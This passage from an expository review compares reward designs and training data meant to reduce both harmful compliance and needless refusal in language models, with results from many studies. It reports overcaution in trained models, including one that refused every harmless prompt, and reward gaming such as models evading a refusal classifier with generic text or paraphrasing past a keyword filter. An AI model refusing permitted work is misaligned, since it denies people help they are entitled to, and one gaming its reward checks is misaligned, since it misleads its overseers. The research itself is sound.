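| Training | Disallowed content, human evaluation | Over-refusal, human evaluation | Disallowed content, WildChat | Over-refusal, XSTest |
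|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Rule-based rewards led to far fewer needless refusals than human safety data, but also to more disallowed content. Mu and colleagues summarize the human evaluation with an F1 score, which weights safety and usefulness equally. The rules scored 97.1 and the human data 91.7. Someone who considers harmful help nine times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the rules only if fewer than about a third of requests were harmful. Most chatbots probably meet that condition, but a model under constant attack might not.

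These models also learned from different example responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Another experiment, on a smaller model, comes closer to doing so. The team added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data and left the prompts and example responses unchanged. Over-refusal fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. (The appendix table seems to have its columns swapped in most rows, so these values follow the order implied by the paper's text.) With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, however, the rules reduced over-refusal by about 10 percentage points and also improved safety. Rules can reduce both errors because they penalize disallowed content as well as refusals.

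The team also tried setting the class weights by hand, from 1 for ideal responses to −1 for disallowed ones, then multiplied them all by 10. Disallowed content fell from 3.8% to 1.4%, and over-refusal rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, though that rise is within the noise. The tenfold penalty on refusals did not reduce them, but the penalty on harm also grew tenfold. In the threshold formula with labelled prompts, raising p from 1 to 10 and H from 9 to 90 lowers the threshold from 0.18 to 0.11, because the reward of 1 for a good answer stays the same. The ratio between the penalties and the reward for helpfulness therefore matters as much as the penalties themselves.

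An early failure shows why an explicit penalty may be needed. The first model trained on the human safety data scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of its training set. The team fixed this by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal. The human-data results above come from the corrected version.

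The weak point of the rules is the grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. On harmless prompts, the reward built on the smallest grader ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons, compared with 1.5% for the largest. Models trained with larger graders also over-refused less.

### Paying for answers only when they are clean

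A bonus for answering is safer if the model receives it only when the answer contains nothing forbidden. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested such a reward on unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. They wanted models to reveal nothing specific about a chosen person, such as Tony Blair or Confucius, but still answer related questions in general terms.

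Their reward was

R = 0.4 · F + 0.6 · N · F

F is 0 if the response contains any phrase from a forbidden list and 1 otherwise. N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is not a refusal. If the response contains no forbidden phrase, an answer can receive a reward of 1.0 and a clear refusal 0.4. Because F multiplies both parts of the reward, a response with a forbidden phrase receives 0 even if it isn't a refusal.

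The bonus still changes which risks are worth taking. Let q now be the chance that an attempted answer leaks. Answering earns 1 − q on average, so it beats refusing whenever q is below 0.6. With F alone as the reward, refusing always earns 1, and no answer can earn more.

Balbastre and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with GRPO, with and without the anti-refusal term. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on answers about broader topics, because GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears among the samples. A separate language model then judged responses to new prompts. The table shows medians over ten people:

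| Model size | Reward | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks in meaning | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | F alone | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 billion | With anti-refusal term | 90.8% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 billion | F alone | 1.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 1.5 billion | With anti-refusal term | 97.5% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 billion | F alone | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| 3 billion | With anti-refusal term | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
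| 7 billion | F alone | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| 7 billion | With anti-refusal term | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |

The two rewards differ only in the anti-refusal term, so comparing them is a rare direct test of rewarding a model for not refusing. In the three smaller models, refusals fell sharply and leaks rose, as expected from the threshold. The largest model showed the opposite pattern. It rarely refused under F alone, so the anti-refusal term had little to correct. The reversal may also be noise, since there was only one training run per person and results varied widely.

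The leaks got through because F checks only for listed words, so a paraphrase passes and still earns the bonus. A third reward used a language model to check for leaks in meaning and gave the full reward only to useful answers on the broader topic that leaked nothing. Refusals earned nothing, so this reward discouraged them even more strongly. Yet the median leak rate was at most 3.3% at every size, and at least 98% of responses were useful on the broader topic. A better check for forbidden content thus did more to prevent leaks than penalizing refusals less would have.

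The refusal classifier also missed some evasions. Some models that skipped the initial fine-tuning learned to produce generic text about AI policy, which the classifier did not count as a refusal.

### Other runs with and without a penalty

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides the closest comparison in safety training. When Qwen3-4B was trained using only the verdicts of a safety classifier, it became almost perfectly safe by refusing at an extremely high rate. A hybrid reward that penalized excessive refusal avoided this and still raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97, as judged by a different classifier. A model that starts out quite unsafe can therefore become much safer even with a refusal penalty. Because the report compares two reward designs, it doesn't show how the result varies with the size of the penalty.

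In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small model trained only on a safety classifier's score also ended up refusing almost everything, which the paper attributes to its limited capacity. But medium-sized models did best with the same reward, so some models may not need the penalty. Neither study trained one model at several values of p, so their results can't be used to test the thresholds derived above.

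### Separate rewards for harmless prompts

A reward can penalize needless refusals without an explicit penalty term. If the reward for harmless prompts measures usefulness, a refusal scores low because it is useless. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards for safety and helpfulness gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than a single preference reward for all prompts.

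Later designs for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, differ mainly in what they score on harmless prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge that rates over-refusal from 0 to 10. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards the model for checking whether the prompt is dangerous, concluding that it isn't, and giving an answer consistent with that conclusion.

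*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives the most informative test of such a design. A reward model scores each response for safety r_s, utility r_u and honesty r_o. The reward is

harmful prompt: R = F · r_s

harmless prompt: R = F · min(r_s, (r_s + r_u + r_o)/3)

Here F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal of a harmless prompt scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. On safety alone, the refusal scores 0.05 higher. If both responses have the required format, the reward is the average of the three scores, which is 0.6 for the refusal and 0.9 for the answer. The refusal therefore receives an implicit penalty of 0.3. The size of this penalty isn't set deliberately but depends on how the reward model scores refusals, so a developer should measure it before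 training.

On harmless prompts, training also subtracts the penalty λ_b · KL(π ‖ π_base), where λ_b = 1 and π_base is the model before safety training. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful prompts, so the model can change freely where it needs to. The penalty works only if the original model seldom over-refuses, and Qwen3-8B refused only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts before safety training.

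The ablation on Qwen3-8B gives over-refusal on those prompts with each part added or removed. All four runs also included training on safe reference answers to harmful prompts:

| Reward for harmless prompts | KL anchor on harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% |

Each part roughly halved over-refusal, and together they removed most of it. Over-refusal was 10.2% before the team added the safe reference answers, so the two parts more than offset the extra refusals that came with those answers.

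It is less clear whether these gains came with more harmful compliance. The paper's average safety error fell from 2.36% with neither part to 1.88% with both, but the two figures can't be the same kind of average. In the main results, 1.88% is the average of three harm benchmarks and XSTest. In the 2.36% case, the XSTest rate of 14.4% would alone add 3.6 points to such an average. The main results for another model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, are easier to interpret. The full method reduced over-refusal from 25.6% under ordinary GRPO to 0.4%. Harmful responses fell on two benchmarks but rose from 18.8% to 20.9% on HarmBench. Since the full method also added the safe reference answers, this rise could be larger with the anti-refusal parts alone.

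### Helping the model tell prompts apart

In the threshold model, raising p reduces one error at the expense of the other, whereas sharpening q reduces both. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, aim to sharpen q with a method called SEAR. They argue that current safety-trained models often use their reasoning only to justify a decision they have already made. SEAR rewards the model for exploring a harmful interpretation of a harmful prompt in its reasoning and for still giving a safe final answer. They expect this exploration to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

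The refusal penalty applies to the harmless prompts, which make up half of the training data. About a tenth of these look like harmful ones. The reward averages the scores of a general reward model and a refusal judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge's rubric runs from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a refusal that also blocks safe, related requests.

For harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the reasoning z and the answer y separately:

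r_h(z) = min(harmfulness of z, 0.3)

r_s(y) = 1 − harmfulness of y

The ceiling of 0.3 keeps the model from gaining more reward by making its reasoning ever more harmful.

Getting the model to optimize both rewards took several attempts. Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. Answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This time the reasoning became less harmful, because harmful reasoning and harmful answers tended to appear together in the starting model, so training for safe answers suppressed both.

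The version that worked applies r_h only to the reasoning and r_s only to the answer, and standardizes each reward separately within a GRPO group. A response with harmful reasoning and a safe answer then gets a positive signal on both parts, whereas summing the two rewards would mix the signals. Training also skips responses whose answer advantage is zero.

The final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averages the weights of four training runs. To compare models, Kim and Kumar combined the rate of resisting attacks, s, with the rate of answering lookalike prompts, c, as √((s² + c²)/2):

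| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
| Sum of both rewards on the whole response | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

All three models used the same refusal judge, training data and starting model. The gain of 0.038 over the answer-only reward therefore measures the effect of the competing rewards, and the experiment can't show what the refusal penalty contributed.

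The formula is also a poor guide to over-refusal because it gives uneven results higher scores. A model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 scores 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both scores 0.900. A model that resists every attack by refusing everything still scores 0.707. The separate rates are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether fewer refusals came with more harm.

Another test suggests that SEAR didn't get its score by weakening safety. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model, then let the original model continue. On one set of harmful prompts, the average safety of the final answers was 0.901 for SEAR, 0.894 for the summed rewards and 0.869 for the answer-only reward. On a second set, the scores were 0.815, 0.798 and 0.769. SEAR's lead over the summed rewards was small on both sets.

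## Scoring safe and useful answers above refusals

A refusal penalty treats every response as either an answer or a refusal, but many requests allow something in between. For example, a model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, without instructions for using them. OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025 to teach models to give such answers. The reward gives refusals no special credit. It falls with the severity of any safety policy violation, and among safe responses it rises with usefulness. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as the next step after rule-based rewards.

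### The supervised stage

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate example responses. To make an example, the team adds to a safety-related prompt the written policy for its category (such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing) and tells a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The team then trains the model on the original prompt, without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

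OpenAI had used the same procedure for o1 and o3, but there the instruction was to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training offers three choices:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely answer even part of the request

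OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought, or closely resembled, advice for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Stated intent still matters. The model refuses someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

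### The reward formula

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer and each return a score from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline or mild one. The helpfulness score is h. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

A response can earn a high h through direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness means doing the task the user stated. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being by offering relevant alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. One score covers both, so a refusal that offers good alternatives can still earn a substantial reward.

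Balbastre and colleagues also multiplied their reward by a safety term, but theirs was either 0 or 1. With a graded s, a response that mildly violates the policy can beat a fully safe one. If the safe response has helpfulness h₀, the violating response earns more when

s > h₀ / h

Suppose a bare refusal has h₀ = 0.05 and a refusal with good alternatives has h₀ = 0.5. A fully helpful answer (h = 1) needs a safety score above 0.05 to outscore the first and above 0.5 to outscore the second. The strictness of the reward therefore depends partly on how highly the helpfulness model rates safe alternatives. The formula has no harm budget or multiplier, so it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harmful compliance.

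### One request, three outputs

In the paper's main example, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The request is dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a legitimate purpose, such as a fireworks display, or a harmful one. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to comply or refuse, supplied the calculations. It refused when the team asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. GPT-5 responded to the first wording by withholding the numbers, referring the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified firing systems, and offering to draft a checklist for the vendor.

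The scores below are illustrative. The harm-only reward is simply s:

| Output | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Harm-only reward | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| High-level guidance | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Bare refusal | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A harm-only reward favours the refusal because the safety model rates the guidance as slightly less safe. If it rated both as equally safe, their rewards would tie and training would still not favour the guidance. Under the safe-completion reward, the guidance receives more than ten times the reward of the refusal.

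The product separates the full answer from the refusal less reliably. If the safety model mistakenly scored the full answer 0.1 instead of 0, it would earn 0.10, twice as much as the refusal. The guidance would still earn the most, but training can reinforce it only if the model sometimes produces it, which the supervised stage makes more likely.

### Safety, severity and helpfulness

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Automated graders scored the responses, and a classifier labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious.

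In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, though safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

A grader without access to OpenAI's policy rated how harmful the unsafe responses were. In both comparisons, those from the safe-completion models were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses to these prompts, so its overall rate of moderately or highly harmful responses must have been at least 65% lower. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these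 prompts.

Helpfulness was rated from 1 to 4, and only for safe responses. In the controlled comparison, it rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. On the biology prompts, it rose by about 0.5. The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2, and suitable alternatives 3. It doesn't mean more harmful compliance, because unsafe responses were excluded. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from better refusals of requests that the model should refuse anyway. The small gain on benign prompts is better evidence about over-refusal, but the paper doesn't convert it into a refusal rate.

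OpenAI also asked people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy:

| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled comparison is the better evidence for the method, but it may not isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the supervised examples changed too. The paper also doesn't specify whether the refusal-trained model learned the old or the new policy on wrongdoing.

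### Whether OpenAI still uses it

OpenAI continues to work on safe completion, and the "Safe Completions" section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ordinary conversations, users under 18 and tasks in which the model takes actions. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with policy. A bare refusal would normally comply, so OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures.

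OpenAI still uses the name, but that doesn't establish that it still multiplies h by s. OpenAI also still teaches models when to refuse. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra learned to apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company flags as potentially high risk.

### Labels that don't treat refusal as safest

Constrained training can apply the same idea through its labels. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that read images and text. Its harmlessness ratings run from −3 to 3, and negative scores mean harm. Under its detailed criteria, a plain refusal always scores 0. A refusal that offers a meaningful next step or some reasoning can score 1, and only a detailed explanation that discourages harm can score 2 or 3.

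In one example, a user asks how to coerce colleagues without anyone noticing. One response simply declines, while the other explains why coercion is unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people. The judge rated the second response both safer and more helpful.

With such labels, a high multiplier λ pushes the model toward explaining and redirecting instead of refusing. Suppose the redirecting response has a helpfulness reward of 1 and the plain refusal 0. If a cost model trained on ordinary labels gives the redirection a cost of 0.2 and the refusal 0, the redirection scores 1 − 0.2λ, and training favors the refusal once λ exceeds 5. If the new labels lower the cost of the redirection to −2, it scores 1 + 2λ and beats the refusal at any λ.

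However, the labels could replace one kind of over-refusal with another. When a user asked how people bypass security measures, the aligned model gave advice on passwords and software updates. The judge called this more helpful than the original response but noted that it didn't directly address the question. On a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, similar labels could reward a lecture or unwanted advice over the answer the user needs.

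Ji and colleagues report average improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The effect of the rule on its own is unknown because they ran no comparison with labels that treat refusal as safest. GPT-4o judged the finished models by the same criteria, so the evaluation also favoured explanations over plain refusals.

### What partial answers can leak

A partial answer can reveal something useful to a malicious user, whereas a bare refusal reveals almost nothing. Whether the partial answer is worth that risk depends on how much it leaks. Take the earlier threshold model, in which a full answer is worth 1 to a harmless user and costs 9 if the user is malicious. Let a partial answer be worth 0.6 to the harmless user and cost L if the user is malicious. It beats refusing when the probability of harm q satisfies

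q < 0.6 / (0.6 + L)

If L is 0.2, the model should give the partial answer up to a 75% chance of harm. If L is 2, the threshold falls to 23%. If the answer keeps 60% of its value for malicious users as well, L is 5.4 and the threshold is 10%, the same as for the full answer. Holding back detail helps only if it reduces the answer's value more for malicious users than for legitimate ones.

OpenAI's best evidence against the objection comes from the human reviewers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by 33%. That share covers all responses, so an increase in milder failures can't distort it, as it could distort the severity figures for unsafe responses alone. But OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on knowledge work in general, and they might miss a detail that would help a specialist. The automated safety grader is limited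 by its policy, which permits high-level help, so it doesn't count whatever such help reveals as a violation.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, provide independent evidence that high-level answers can be risky. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models. An automated grader judged the responses to the dual-use prompts:

| Type of response | Rated unsafe |
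|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Leaving out the steps did not make answers safer on average. An abstract answer can still identify a weak point or explain why an attack works. But models may have chosen high-level answers for the riskiest prompts, so the table doesn't show whether making the same answer less specific would make it safer. Refusals were too rare for a comparison. The grader was least accurate on dual-use prompts, where its severity ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

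GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for answers that were both safe and helpful. But after giving an unsafe answer to a dual-use prompt, it could often identify, when shown the prompt again, that it should have limited its answer or refused. Uppaal and colleagues link this pattern to the model's safe-completion training. The model seems to have learned which kind of response to give, but it still sometimes includes dangerous detail.

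OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar tension in biology. These figures are for the models alone, without the monitors that OpenAI adds in deployment:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal of benign prompts | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe responses to dual-use prompts | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Unsafe responses to severe-risk prompts | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |

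Over-refusal fell sharply, while unsafe responses became somewhat more common. OpenAI calls the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol a slight safety regression. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this change to safe-completion training, and the older GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three measures except over-refusal. OpenAI's monitors also block some dual-use help that the model would give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

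The results of Uppaal and colleagues suggest that such a reward should give more credit for concrete help with a safer task than for a vague answer to the risky one. The safety model also has to account for what an abstract answer reveals. If it gives every answer without instructions a score of 1, the product h · s will be highest for the most informative of them, including those that leak the most.

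## Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Floors, caps and penalties apply only to the prompts in the training data. If the data include no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a model can meet any refusal cap, incur no refusal penalty and still refuse every such prompt it receives after release. How often it refuses them depends on how far the refusals it learned on harmful prompts generalize to similar harmless ones.

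### How refusal spreads between prompts

A training step on one prompt changes parameters that the model also uses for every other prompt. If a small step of size η makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ is approximately

change in log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log P(refusal | x′), ∇ log P(refusal | x)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when the same parameter changes make refusal more likely on both prompts.

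Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured a related similarity between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, using gradients of the model's scores for the first token of its response. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. In the smallest model, the similarity between them was high from the start and stayed roughly constant, so ordinary fine-tuning did not separate them. For part of training, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms was about 10%.

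A calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice of harmless data matters. Suppose a model initially refuses 50% of harmful prompts and 2% of lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusal training raises the log-odds of refusing harmful prompts by 5, and a share s of that change carries over to lookalikes. Training on answers to lookalikes lowers their log-odds of refusal by 3, and the same share s of that change carries over to harmful prompts. Training on answers to ordinary prompts also lowers their log-odds of refusal by 3, but only a fifth of that change carries over to harmful prompts and lookalikes.

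| Similarity s | Harmless answers in training | Harmful prompts refused | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 99% | 53% |
| 0.8 | To ordinary prompts | 99% | 38% |
| 0.8 | To lookalikes | 93% | 5% |
| 0.4 | None | 99% | 13% |
| 0.4 | To lookalikes | 98% | 1% |

Training on answers to ordinary prompts does little to stop a model from refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because most of the effect is limited to ordinary prompts. Training on answers to these lookalike prompts helps much more, but the model's willingness to answer also spreads to harmful prompts, so it refuses fewer of them. Reducing the similarity between lookalike and harmful prompts eases this trade-off.

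*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* suggests why refusal training has such a strong effect. Refusals are repetitive, so their gradients on different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up. A few directions, which the paper calls the refusal subspace, capture most of the variation in these gradients. Gradients for answering harmless lookalikes vary more in direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful prompts were also more similar to those for refusing a lookalike than to those for answering it.

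Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the refusal of harmless prompts to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request to help create a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and refusal training links both to refusing. To isolate the triggers, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else.

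Before fine-tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B refused only 4% of these rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With 80% of the weight on answers to harmless prompts, it still refused 71%. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts again and dropped more of the original details, refusals fell to 45%.

### Building a set of lookalikes

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. As part of that work they built FakeHarm, a set of lookalike prompts, starting from 18 ways in which a harmless prompt can look harmful:

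| Type | Why the prompt is harmless | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | The context points to a word's innocent meaning | 3,302 |
| Figurative language | The violent wording is an idiom | 2,537 |
| Safe targets | The dangerous verb applies to something like an object | 1,522 |
| Safe contexts | The sensitive term belongs to a legitimate profession | 1,114 |
| Political metaphors | Campaigns often use the language of combat | 1,040 |
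| Policy terminology | The term is standard in law, defence or policy | 762 |
| Cross-cultural terms | The term only sounds dangerous to outsiders | 742 |
| Religious doctrine | The question is academic and neutral | 110 |
| Definitions | The user asks what something means, not how to do it | 108 |
| Historical events | The user asks for facts about a conflict or atrocity | 95 |
| Discrimination, no group involved | The target isn't human | 90 |
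| Journalism and satire | The exaggeration is conventional | 89 |
| Privacy, fictional | The personal details belong to an invented character | 85 |
| Privacy, public | The information is already public | 84 |
| Real people | The user asks about someone's public record | 75 |
| Statistics | The figures concern populations or policy | 75 |
| Fictional characters | The harmful theme is clearly fictional | 65 |
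| Nonsensical discrimination | The claim about a real group is impossible | 60 |

In one type of harmless prompt, the target is safe, as in a question about killing a Linux process. A language model wrote five short prompts for each combination of a type with a topic or context, and the team discarded near-duplicates. Seven of the types account for 92% of the final set, so the set is less varied than the list of types suggests.

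WildGuard, a classifier that judges both prompts and responses, then removed 157 of the 12,175 prompts as harmful. Qwen3-8B, the model the team planned to train, answered the remaining 12,018. WildGuard removed another 63 prompts because it classified the responses as refusals, leaving 11,955.

Using the model's own answers avoids pulling it toward another model's style. In a separate test with about 5,000 general prompts, the team replaced answers from another source with verified answers from Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on the XSTest lookalikes fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The new answers differed in both source and verification, so either difference could explain the result.

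The drawback of filtering by the model's own answers is that it removes the prompts the model refuses most persistently. This loss was small for Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused, but larger in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* by Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026). They collected harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. A typical example is an innocent request placed inside a long role-play scene. They sampled four responses to each prompt, kept the prompt only if at least one response was not a refusal, and used one such response as the training answer.

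Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. If its refusals had been random, it would have refused about one prompt in a thousand four times in a row, but it did so for about 9% of them. Those prompts account for roughly half of all refusals, and none of them entered the training data. A developer could recover some of them by asking the model again with an instruction to help. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly retried harmful prompts with stronger instructions, which reduced the share without a usable refusal from 20% on the first attempt to 0.2%.

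### Adding harmful counterparts

If every training prompt with dangerous wording is harmless, the model may learn to ignore the danger, so the data also need harmful prompts with similar wording or topics. López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful training prompt into a pair on the same topic, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Many developers would want a model to answer both. The researchers acknowledge that it is up to whoever deploys the model to decide where the boundary lies.

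The training teaches the model to imitate refusals on harmful prompts and uses a KL penalty to keep its behavior on harmless ones close to where it started. The penalty also tends to preserve any over-refusal the model already has, but Qwen3-8B had little, refusing only 2% of the harmless XSTest lookalikes before training. A model that refused more of them would need to be trained directly on answers to such prompts.

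Gupta and colleagues chose harmful counterparts that exposed the model's weaknesses. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. About 2,400 jailbreaks succeeded at least once but not every time. These were useful because the model could still improve on them and had already produced a safe response to copy. The team trained on either the half that succeeded most often or a random half, alternating each harmful prompt with a harmless one written in the style of a jailbreak.

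### The effect on both errors

The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for two sizes of Llama. Successful jailbreaks measure harmful compliance:

| Model | Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
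| 8B | Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None (starting model) | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B | Random half and lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Adding harmless lookalikes reversed part of the over-refusal and a little of the safety gain. Every mixed model still refused more harmless prompts than its starting model. On a second set of harmful prompts, the 8B model trained on the random half and lookalikes complied 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% before any training. No run mixed jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, so the experiment can't show whether lookalikes work better than ordinary data.

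López-Ávila and colleagues also saw over-refusal rise sharply when they trained only on refusals. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals of about 40,000 harmful political prompts reduced unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. In a comparison based on a smaller set of refusals, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a similar harmful one. Over-refusal on held-out political lookalikes fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. That 4.2-point drop is close to the largest difference they saw between random seeds on this measure, 3.1 points.

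FakeHarm also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but its effect on harmful compliance is unclear. The paper's text reports fewer unsafe responses than with refusal-only training, while a figure caption reports a rise from near zero. The caption seems more plausible, since a rate near zero can't fall much.

### Matched prompts and ordinary prompts

Xue and colleagues compared lookalikes with ordinary data directly. As harmless training data they used either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or just 248 prompts made from the refusal triggers. They tested ordinary fine-tuning, a variant in which refusals follow a short compliant opening, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table gives refusals of lookalikes from OR-Bench and the share of harmful prompts from SorryBench that the model did not refuse:

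| Model and method | Lookalikes refused: before training | With Alpaca | With triggers | Harmful prompts not refused: before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, fine-tuning | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
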